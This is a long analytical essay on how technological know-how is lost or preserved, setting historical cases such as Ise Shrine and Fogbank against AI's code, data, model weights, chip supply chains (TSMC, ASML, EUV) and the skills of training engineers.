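The twenty-year cycle keeps builders in practice and also maintains the supply of materials. Since 1923 the shrine has followed a long-term forestry plan intended to make it self-sufficient in cypress. Polaroid's last factory had no such arrangement with its chemical suppliers.

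Ise's carpenters also need work between rebuildings, and a wider market for similar skills helps provide it. Kyoto Journal interviewed Kawai Takami, who worked on the rebuilding completed in 2013 and now spends most of his time on other traditional buildings or teaching.

That wider market may explain how the shrine could be rebuilt after a long gap. Prolonged war stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years after 1462, although popular accounts often claim it has happened every twenty years for 1,300 years. Nobody who rebuilt the Inner Shrine in 1462 can have been alive to help in 1585. According to Samurai Archives' *Ise Shrine*, the imperial court could not pay for the work, and the warlords who were unifying Japan later helped to fund its revival.

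The craft survived the lapse, so regular rebuilding was probably not the only thing keeping it alive. Some work at the shrine probably continued. *仮殿遷宮の研究* (Horikawa, 2021), a study of the shrine's temporary halls, describes priests moving the deity into such halls during the lapse. Carpenters elsewhere in Japan were also still building in wood.

The builders of 1585 may not have reproduced the earlier shrine exactly, either. *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi* argues that builders refined the design after 1868 and that today's shrine is an unreliable guide to its ancient form. Yamagishi, in *神社建築史研究の課題*, claims more broadly that Japanese shrine architecture kept changing through the medieval and early modern periods. People can clearly still build a fine shrine by hand, but it is much less certain that anyone still has the precise techniques of 690, because each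 generation could compare its work only with the previous building.

This protection is expensive. The current rebuilding costs $390 million (Associated Press, 2025), or about $20 million for each year of the cycle. That annual figure is nearly as much as NNSA spent in total to solve Fogbank's production problems. The worshippers are paying for a shrine, and preserving the skills is a side benefit. An organisation that wanted only the skills might reasonably let some lapse and pay to relearn them later.

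### Why the cases cannot give probabilities

People remember Greek fire and Damascus steel because they were impressive and their loss makes a good story. Historians and auditors rarely study techniques that lapsed and came back without trouble. Suppose 1,000 secret processes, each confined to one plant, stop for ten years, and 990 restart with only minor problems. Historians will write about the other ten. Their readers will see that all ten were secret and confined to one plant, and may conclude that this combination usually leads to loss, even though 99% of the processes that shared it survived.

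There is a bias in the other direction too, because unnoticed losses leave no record. Panigrahy suggests that this could make the steady growth of human knowledge an illusion. He offers an argument rather than data, but unnoticed losses are possible. British ships carried weak lime juice for about fifteen years before Nares's expedition exposed the problem, and a navy with no interest in the Arctic might have taken much longer to find out.

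Nine cases are also far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, which can be present or absent in 64 combinations. Hindsight affects the entries too, because people who know that a craft disappeared are inclined to assume that its makers relied on tacit knowledge or misunderstood their materials. The cases can show how a loss happens and where to look for weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate a technology's chance of being lost.

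### A checklist

These questions apply to a technology that still works. If it has separable parts, as frontier AI does, the questions need to be answered for each part, because losing one may stop the others from working.

1. How many people can do the work now, in each speciality, and could one event remove them all?
2. If the work stopped, would they move to something closely related and keep teaching, or scatter?
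3. Have competent newcomers ever succeeded using only the records?
4. Which materials, machines and suppliers does the process need, and would they survive a fall in demand?
5. Do the makers know which properties of their materials and methods matter, and have they kept samples and measurements in case they are wrong?
6. If the results got worse, who would notice, and how soon?
7. Does anyone elsewhere have the same ability, and would they share it? If so, a local loss need not last long.
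8. Could a rival or later method give the same result, and would users accept it? If so, recovery may become cheaper over time, even as the original experts die.

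## AI's ideas, code, data and weights

Ideas, code, data and weights are information, so people can copy them exactly, which nobody could do with a batch of Fogbank. An exact copy keeps even the details that nobody has noticed. If the staff at Y-12 could have copied their 1980s ingredient like a computer file, the copy would have contained the useful impurity. The main dangers for these four layers are that too few people hold a copy and that the copy is incomplete. Both depend on how much developers publish.

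| Layer | Who holds copies | What is public | What would remove every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas and code | universities, companies, hobbyists and archives in many countries | papers, technical reports and working programs | destruction of libraries and computers worldwide |
| Unpublished ideas and code | the company that developed them, and partly its former staff | hints, until a rival works them out | the company closes and its staff scatter |
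| Public data | the organisations that collect it and anyone who has downloaded it | the data itself | the hosts withdraw it and every user deletes it |
| Private data | the developer and sometimes its suppliers | usually a short description | a decision to delete it, or the closure of a few firms |
| Open weights | anyone who has downloaded them | the weights, but rarely the training data | every holder deletes them |
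| Closed weights | one company, perhaps in several data centres | only the model's answers | a decision, a bankruptcy or an attack at that company |

### What developers publish and what they withhold

Most of the basic method for training a frontier model is public. Papers describe the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Free software such as PyTorch carries out the calculations. Developers of open-weight models also publish technical reports on their newer methods. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek has described GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

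Public code is especially hard to lose. A programmer who copies a project in the usual way gets its whole history as well as the current version, so thousands of people hold backups without intending to. Archives of open-source software keep additional copies.

The published record still has gaps. Open-weight developers often keep secret the proportions of web pages, code and other text in their training data. Closed companies also withhold much of how they train models to reason and how they shape a model's character, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck still guesses that joining a frontier company would tell him only about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But he was thinking of information that helps make AI safe, and he already hears a lot from company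 staff, so a stranger trying to rebuild a frontier model would probably be missing more.

Rivals have usually worked out important secrets quickly. By November 2023, OpenAI had an early form of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and several other companies had their own reasoning models within months, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI also reports that a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

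Like the countries that built atomic bombs after Hiroshima, these teams had the advantage of knowing that the task was possible. They were also already working in the field and had staff and computers. Their success shows that one company's secrets are unlikely to disappear while its rivals are still working. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the companies stopped at once.

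Published methods don't remove the need for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, although they can read the same papers as everyone else. The gap between public and private methods may grow. Buck and Anders expect the leading company to become more secretive if its own AI systems speed up its research, because it would be under less pressure to release its best models.

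### The falling cost of remaking GPT-2

Unlike Fogbank, which became harder to make after production stopped, GPT-2 has become far cheaper to match. OpenAI announced this language model in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since published two sets of code that can train a model of roughly the same ability from scratch.

| Date | Rented hardware | Training time | Approximate cost |
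|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 2 hours | $48 |

The first and third rows come from a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy later estimated the 2019 cost by assuming 32 chips at $8 an hour each for 168 hours, but Morales had written in 2024 that the number of hours was unknown (*Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). By January 2026 the cost had fallen about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

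Between 2019 and 2024, the training time fell to a seventh, and the hourly rent fell from $256 to $28, largely because of better chips. But Karpathy used the same kind of machine in 2024 and 2026, so the further drop from 24 hours to two must have come mainly from better software, methods and data, which people had published for anyone to use.

Many of the improvements came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each entrant can start from the previous record-holder's code, so nobody has to rediscover an improvement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out that such contests can also be used to compare AI agents' contributions with people's. It mentions reports that agents have already found ways to speed up Karpathy's newer project.

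Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) includes the code for every main stage of building a chatbot, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. A user rents a machine and runs one script. Karpathy says talking to the resulting chatbot is like talking to a kindergartener.

The 2026 runs only had to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests and could use a different design and different data, so they did not remake GPT-2 itself. They are closer to the F-1B, which would have replaced an old rocket engine with a better one, than to Fogbank, which had to match the original. The 2024 run copied GPT-2's size, but Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's write-up, mentions that he had not tested the result comprehensively.

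The figures also cover only the rent for computers. In 2024, the forum commenter StartledWatermelon objected that Karpathy had left out the value of his own time, and that he had reproduced the model but not the research that led to it. Both objections are fair, but the second matters less for a loss of know-how, because people relearning a technique don't have to repeat the research that its inventors wrote down.

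The more serious problem with the comparison is that people never stopped training language models. The field grew enormously after 2019, and each of Karpathy's projects drew on what others had learned in the meantime. If everyone had stopped in 2020, the old code would probably still work, but most of the later improvements would not exist. Mistakes are also quicker to find than they were with Fogbank, because a change to *nanochat* can be tested on a small model in about five minutes.

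GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Karpathy puts his run at about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Epoch AI lists a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than a million times as many. The falling cost of GPT-2 shows that anyone can now repeat what was an advanced technique in 2019, but not that a newcomer could repeat a frontier training run.

### Could anyone gather the same data again?

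The biggest improvement on *nanochat*'s leaderboard since January 2026 came from new data. In March, Karpathy and another contributor switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, and training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

None of Karpathy's runs used GPT-2's original data, because OpenAI never released it. OpenAI had said only that it took the text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Other web text worked, but it would not have if GPT-2 had depended on something peculiar to those pages, as Fogbank depended on its impurity. Karpathy's first reproduction, of the smallest GPT-2 in May 2024, cost $20 and used a public collection called FineWeb (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

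FineWeb is drawn from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name collects and gives away. Many companies and universities have copies of part of it. TIME's *In the Loop* summarises an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found that the foundation had apparently failed to honour publishers' requests to remove their articles. If the foundation complies, later versions of the archive will contain less.

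Nobody could collect exactly the same data again from the live web, because many pages from 2019 have changed or disappeared and a new collection would include a lot of text written by AI models. Reproducing the data exactly therefore requires a saved copy. Similar data would probably do for most purposes, although a developer might find out only after an expensive training run that something was missing.

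In 2022, OpenAI deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3, an important model and the successor to GPT-2. Its lawyers disclosed this during a copyright case, explaining that the company no longer used the collections. The researchers who had assembled them had left. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives the size of each collection but does not list the books. Unless somebody kept another copy, nobody can now repeat GPT-3's training exactly. This hardly matters in practice, because developers have since trained much better models on other data.

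Recent models also depend on data that is not on the web, including people's ratings of answers and worked examples by specialists. Developers also use training environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that checks the result. For instance, a model might have to repair a piece of software until it passes a set of tests. Environments are code, so a developer can copy them exactly, but often only the developer and its supplier have them. If both closed, somebody could write new tasks, but would have to guess which of the old ones had taught the model something important.

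A surviving model can replace some missing data. Developers often train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers to a large number of questions, a method loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that around four billion tokens (words or fragments of words) are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's answers, a 32-billion-weight version of another model, Qwen, scored 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-weight version scored only 28.9%.

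A surviving model can produce new teaching material on request, whereas a surviving sword gives a smith only something to compare his work with. This would make relearning much easier, though not automatic. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. Developers of a new model would therefore still need environments in which it could practise.

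### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't take back the copies. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it because they had skipped a safety test. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. To remove a popular model completely, somebody would have to find every drive that holds a copy. A model with a few dozen downloads is much more likely to be lost, particularly if its owners rely on one website to store it.

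Open-weight models are also close to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, the private tests often ran on outside companies' servers, which may have made the open models perform worse. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. Buck and Anders note that open-weight developers probably train on answers from closed models, a practice called distillation, so their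 methods may be further behind than their scores suggest.

But a few months' difference matters less if the open models can do the same work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

If every closed model disappeared tomorrow, the best models left would therefore be about as capable as the frontier was four to eight months earlier. That could change, because companies sometimes reverse their policies. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success, according to Epoch AI. If all the leading developers stopped releasing weights, the existing copies would survive but gradually fall further behind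 the frontier.

### Closed weights and retired models

A closed company protects its weights by limiting who can copy them. This makes theft less likely, but it also means that one disaster or decision can remove every copy. Byzantine secrecy about Greek fire had the same drawback.

When a company "retires" a model, it usually keeps the weights. It stops running the model for customers because each extra model it offers takes up expensive hardware, while storing the weights costs far less. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said when announcing the removal that other companies' software could still use the model (OpenAI, 2026).

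Anthropic has made the clearest promise to preserve old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used heavily inside the company from then on. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies.

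OpenAI's statements have been less formal. When the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. He later suggested that OpenAI might one day share a copy as a "museum artifact", according to TIME.

None of this protects the weights if the company fails. Anthropic's minimum guarantee lasts only as long as the company does, and somebody else would need a copy after that. A liquidator or a buyer might keep the weights as a valuable asset, or might wipe the drives to save money. A company could make a stronger promise by placing a copy with an independent archive, but that would also give thieves another target.

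No leading developer is known to have destroyed the last copy of a major released model, but outsiders can't check, and a company has little reason to announce such a loss. Some smaller models have probably been lost. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A government can order a closed model deleted because it knows who has the copies.

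Customers lose more than the developer when a model is retired. Many train a closed model further on their own examples, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* notes that these customised versions generally stop working when the company retires the original. A customer who kept the examples can repeat the training on a newer model, but may not get the same behaviour. Intermediate versions are also at risk. In *AI model history is being lost*, Vale worries that companies revise their models so often that they have little reason to save each version.

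A stored file can also become unreadable without anyone noticing, just as the Royal Navy's lime juice lost its strength unnoticed. Regular use is a good way to catch this. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*), so somebody would soon notice if it stopped working.

### What people need to use a copy

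People can run a model's weights without being able to train another, much as NASA's young engineers fired F-1 gas generators that others had built. But weights don't wear out as hardware does, and a thousand people can experiment on identical copies. They can also adapt the model by training it further, or store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, sometimes a laptop or phone.

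People can't read a model's data mix, the order of its training stages or the experiments that failed along the way from its weights. If every developer closed and only the weights survived, people could still use today's models but might lose the know-how for making better ones.

The weights are also useless without a description of the formula they belong to. A user needs the table that converts text into numbers, the settings, and software that works with the available hardware. Software goes out of date quickly, because a program written for one chip may depend on several other programs that are no longer maintained. Karpathy expects *nanochat* to run on most hardware that supports PyTorch, but warns that he has not tried all of it.

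Programmers can rewrite a model's software if its design is public. Karpathy's llm.c project trained GPT-2 in 2024 with about 4,000 lines of code and without PyTorch. A larger model with an unpublished design would be much harder to revive, especially if the people who ran it were gone. It would also need far more computing power, which depends on having AI chips, though running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

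Anyone who revived an old model would need to check that it worked properly. A small mistake in the new software might make the model slightly worse without stopping it, and nobody would remember exactly how well it used to perform. An archive could help reveal such mistakes by storing a few hundred questions with the model's original answers and the exact settings that produced them. Y-12 could have kept sealed samples of its ingredients for the same reason, but the AI archive would take up almost no space.

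## AI's chips

Weights and code are useless without chips, which can't be copied like files. Chips have to be manufactured, and one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Making chips is like making Fogbank in that much of the skill is tacit, the plants are highly specialised and very few firms can do the work. But Fogbank had only one customer, while chipmakers supply the makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers as well as AI companies.

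### From design to finished chip

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC builds the circuits in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines follow the pattern to remove or add material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

TSMC then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. It mounts the dies on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep the dies running. This packaging method is called CoWoS. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the die and the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. It takes about 16 weeks to go from fabricating the die to shipping the chip.

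| Step | Who can do it | Share of 2025 supply used by the four largest AI chip designers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | no estimate |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (about 90%), with Samsung and Intel far behind | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | over 90% by value |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, though rivals have similar methods | over 90% |

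Epoch AI estimated the fabrication and usage figures for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon from sales, prices and chip sizes, because the companies do not publish them. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking business lower, at 72.5%, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese company SMIC. The 72.5% figure includes older kinds of chip, for which TSMC has more competition.

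Some of these firms' suppliers are just as hard to replace. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors instead of lenses, and only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors that are good enough.

### Copying a working plant

Chipmakers judge a process by its yield, the share of dies that work. A new plant can have the same machines and written instructions as an old one and still get a lower yield, because hundreds of steps affect one another.

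In the 1980s, Japanese competitors could make Intel's own products more cheaply than Intel could. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett recalled how the company studied other manufacturers and eventually standardised production across its factories. Previously, engineers setting up each new plant had changed the process to improve it or to suit equipment they already had. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reviewed one of Intel's older processes and found that these uncontrolled changes could limit output.

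Intel's answer, "Copy Exactly", was to reproduce the plant where the process had been developed, including details that seemed unimportant, such as the pipes connected to each machine. Engineers then compared measurements from the two plants at each stage and investigated any difference. Gasser reported higher output for three later generations of chips, although he worked for Intel.

The Copy Exactly rule protects a factory from the kind of mistake that spoiled Fogbank. Engineers would normally welcome a cleaner ingredient, but under the rule somebody has to justify the change, even if nobody can say what harm it could do. However, the method needs a working plant to copy. If every plant had closed, engineers would have only records of the old ones. Copying also preserves a process without improving it, and Intel later fell behind TSMC.

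TSMC's first plant in Arizona shows how well a process can be moved while the original plant is still running. TSMC relocated hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Arizona, and trained American engineers in Taiwan. Rest of World, a technology news site, interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and reported that the company was struggling to reconcile Taiwanese and American ways of working. The start of full production slipped from 2024 to 2025. *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*, in Tom's Hardware, attributes the delay to a shortage of skilled labour. Building a plant takes skilled workers too, so the delay does not measure how hard the process was to teach.

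Trial production in Arizona began in April 2024. Within months the yield had reportedly caught up with that of a TSMC plant in southern Taiwan, and by October it was higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). TSMC does not publish its yields, so outsiders can't check these reports. The Arizona plant was also copying a process that TSMC had already mastered in Taiwan. Still, the transfer clearly worked. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, TSMC said in October 2026 that it had finished building its second Arizona plant and was installing the equipment. It expected production to start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned.

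### China's attempt to build EUV machines

China is trying to acquire the most specialised part of this know-how without ASML's help. The United States and its allies do not let the company sell EUV machines there. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team at a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, using parts from ASML machines.

The team included former ASML engineers, some of them working under false names. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* identifies one of the engineers as Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light sources, and adds that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had been trying to recruit ASML staff since at least 2020. One anonymous source told Reuters that the prototype would have been impossible without the engineers' knowledge. The claim fits Collins's finding that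 nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

Even with the former employees' help, the machine had not made a working chip by October 2026, though it could generate EUV light, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The government wants the machine to produce chips in 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. Some outside experts doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within ten years.

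The light source shows how much work remains. In a commercial machine, lasers hit tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. The machine needs about 500 watts of this light. In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up separate from the Shenzhen project, exhibited a source that it said produced more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the roughly 10 watts that ASML had in 2007, but notes that Langdao apparently measured the light at the source, before losses on the way to the wafer. Langdao did not switch the source on at the exhibition, so its figures are unconfirmed.

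ASML's engineers also never held all the necessary know-how. Jacobs points out in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that much of it belongs to ASML's suppliers and research partners. A former ASML employee may know exactly what a Zeiss mirror has to do without knowing how to make one, just as the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos knew what a finished bomb component should be like.

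China's effort helps show how hard EUV lithography would be to relearn, since the country has money, thousands of engineers, experienced staff and pieces of the original machines. But export controls also keep it from buying many ordinary components and getting help from foreign suppliers, so we can't tell how much of the delay comes from missing skill. China has had more success with deep ultraviolet lithography, an older technology that prints coarser features in a single exposure. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing machines that use it. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

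### How chipmaking does on the checklist

TSMC employs more than 83,000 people, but 87% of them work in Taiwan, which also has over 90% of its capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. A war or a major earthquake there could therefore stop much of the work at once. Some specialities may also depend on a few dozen people, despite the company's size.

Newcomers have not shown that they can do the work from records alone. In Arizona they worked beside experienced colleagues, and in China they have not yet succeeded even with experienced colleagues and original parts. Copy Exactly exists because engineers don't know which details matter.

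Chipmakers, though, can discover what has gone wrong much more easily than the Fogbank team could. They test their products constantly, so they soon notice when a harmful change lowers the yield, and they can compare a bad batch with good ones from the same month or from another plant.

Samsung and Intel also have advanced fabrication processes, although a chip designed for TSMC needs substantial reworking before another company can produce it. ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips, has no comparable rival. If it closed, its existing machines could keep working, but only while somebody could service them and supply spare parts.

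### Would phones keep the skill alive?

If AI companies stopped buying chips, TSMC would lose a large part of its income, but probably not its ability to make advanced chips. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers. Most of the rest went into phones and other computers, so engineers would keep practising the same skills.

AI's share has probably risen since. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones. High-performance computing includes processors for ordinary computers as well as AI chips. Even if all of that revenue had disappeared, phones alone would still have brought in about $9.8 billion that quarter. That is roughly three times what Samsung's contract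 chipmaking business earned in the previous quarter, and Samsung maintains an advanced process on that smaller income.

But TSMC would have to shrink. It planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and phone makers could not have paid for expansion on that scale. The next generation of chips might come years later, or never, if too few customers would pay to develop it. Chipmaking would then stagnate at its existing standard, without a loss of know-how.

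Memory and packaging are more exposed, because AI chips used over 90% of the supply in 2025. If those orders stopped, most of the staff would need other work. Some of that work would be closely related, since the three HBM companies also make ordinary memory and TSMC would still package other chips. Both techniques existed before the AI boom. AMD used HBM in gaming graphics cards in 2015, so a small market can support at least a simpler version.

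The danger would be greater among suppliers that make one material or machine mainly for HBM or CoWoS. They could close without much attention, as the makers of Polaroid's chemicals did, and chipmakers might not find out until they tried to restart production.

### How far older chips could substitute

A world without leading-edge chip factories could still run AI models, but running them would cost more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, and energy efficiency about 40% a year. At those rates, it would take ten or eleven chips designed five years earlier to match a new one, and they would use more than five times as much electricity.

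This may be acceptable for running a finished model. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, a type released in 2017, that could run a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model. Its title gives a price of $60 a chip.

Training at the frontier is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together and slow connections between them waste time. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a typical chip design for the largest models 3.9 years after its release. They stopped because better chips had made it uneconomic, so developers with no alternative could keep using it for longer.

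Huawei's Ascend chips are a current example of what a less advanced supply chain can produce. They made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. A country limited to such chips would still have AI, though it would be well behind the frontier.

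### How long the existing chips would last

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If a fraction r fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t, and half are left after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-r)}$$

At a failure rate of 9% a year, this comes to 7.3 years. The 9% is a common figure extrapolated from Meta's training of Llama 3, though later news reports called it a finding by Meta. While training on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) and 72 from their memory in 54 days. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* scaled these up to a full year. But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, because engineers can often reset the chip and carry on.

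*DumpsterCluster* has more recent figures that separate hardware failures from other incidents. In a year of operation, the 128 chips had 58 incidents, and staff fixed 50 of them without replacing anything. The other eight were hardware failures: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. Eight failures among 128 chips is 6.25% a year, a rate that would leave half the stock after about eleven years.

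| What the rate counts | Failures per year | Years until half are left |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions during Meta's training run | 9% | 7 |
| All hardware failures in *DumpsterCluster* | 6.25% | 11 |
| GPU failures alone in *DumpsterCluster* | 0.8% | 88 |

The 88-year estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single failure. A true failure rate of 2% a year could easily have produced only one failure in such a small group, and at that rate half would fail within 34 years.

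A larger study points to a higher rate. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, and found that about 22% had suffered one of two serious kinds of failure. That is about 3.5% a year, and the true rate was higher because many of the chips were not in use for the whole period. GPUs at the top of the cabinets, where the air was warmer, failed sooner than those at the bottom, so owners could probably make their chips last longer by running them cooler.

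All these estimates assume a constant failure rate, but chips may fail faster as they wear out. Newer chips also use much more power than the V100s and may not last as long. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* repeats an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used chips survive only one to three years. That is hard to reconcile with the V100s, but they had already survived several years with previous owners, during which less durable chips may have failed.

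The calculation also leaves out everything around the chip. A broken processor or network card can put several working GPUs out of use if nobody replaces it. A large training run would become impractical well before half the chips had failed, because it needs spare machines to take over from those that break. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from another supercomputer to estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity.

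### When a stoppage becomes a loss

Suppose a disaster closed all of TSMC's plants in Taiwan for five years. New AI chips would be extremely scarce, and companies would have to rely on the ones they had. At the two higher failure rates in the table, 62% to 72% of those would still work after five years. It would be an economic catastrophe, but the know-how would survive if most of the engineers did. They could teach people elsewhere, the Arizona plants could serve as models to copy, and ASML could supply new machines. Most of the delay would come from building and equipping factories, just as building and equipping the new Fogbank plant accounted for most of its cost.

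The newest processes would be at greater risk, because TSMC introduces them in Taiwan before moving them abroad. If the disaster also killed or trapped the people who ran them, TSMC's Arizona site would have only the older processes. Engineers there might then need years of research to reach the latest standard, unless Samsung or Intel could already match it. By the definition used for Fogbank, that would count as a loss of know-how, though only of the last few years' progress.

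Completely losing the ability to make advanced chips would take much more. Production would have to stop in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States for long enough that experienced staff retired or got badly out of practice, and phone and computer makers would have to stop ordering too. A failure at ASML or Zeiss could start such a decline less noticeably, because chipmakers would keep producing with the EUV machines they already owned. The shortage would become serious only as those machines wore out, and by then many of the people who knew how to build them might have left.

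## AI's skilled people and the demand for their work

A company could have the published methods, the code, the data and the chips and still train a poor model. It also needs people who can choose the data, tell a harmless fluctuation in training from a fault, and judge which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. Because very few people had done this for a large language model before 2020, much of the skill is still in the heads of the people who developed it.

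### What engineers decide during a training run

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, published one of the frankest accounts of model training, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The guide describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, on 384 chips for almost a month.

The team first had to choose the data mixture. Published research recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the data, even for models not meant for coding. In the team's tests this made the model worse at English tasks, so they settled on a tenth. Scientific papers can make a small model worse because their style is so specialised, even though they look like ideal material. On earlier projects the team had tried setting the proportions automatically, but this worked no better than careful tests by hand.

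Small tests could also mislead. Many of the team's tests used 100 billion tokens, while the real run was to use 11 trillion. Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply, partly because a storage system was overfull and partly because of a program that indexed the data. The index grew with the length of the run, so short tests had not exposed the problem. After the team replaced the program, the loss (the model's average prediction error) became unusually noisy. They recognised the pattern from a bug a few years earlier, and found that the new program was reading long documents straight through without shuffling the pieces.

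The SmolLM3 team started training again, and the logs looked normal for two days. But after a trillion tokens, the model was scoring below a smaller predecessor at the same stage. The software had split the model between chips and used the same random seed for each part, so the starting weights were not independent. The team found the fault within a day and restarted from the beginning. They had noticed the low scores only because they had test results from part-trained versions of the earlier model. Y-12's engineers had no such comparison when the new Fogbank failed.

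Larger models are often less stable in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, covers six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. That model's training loss sometimes jumped without warning. A monitoring program checked the loss every half hour and, if it stayed too high, restarted training from a recently saved copy. The run went back to an older copy than the latest one 40 times.

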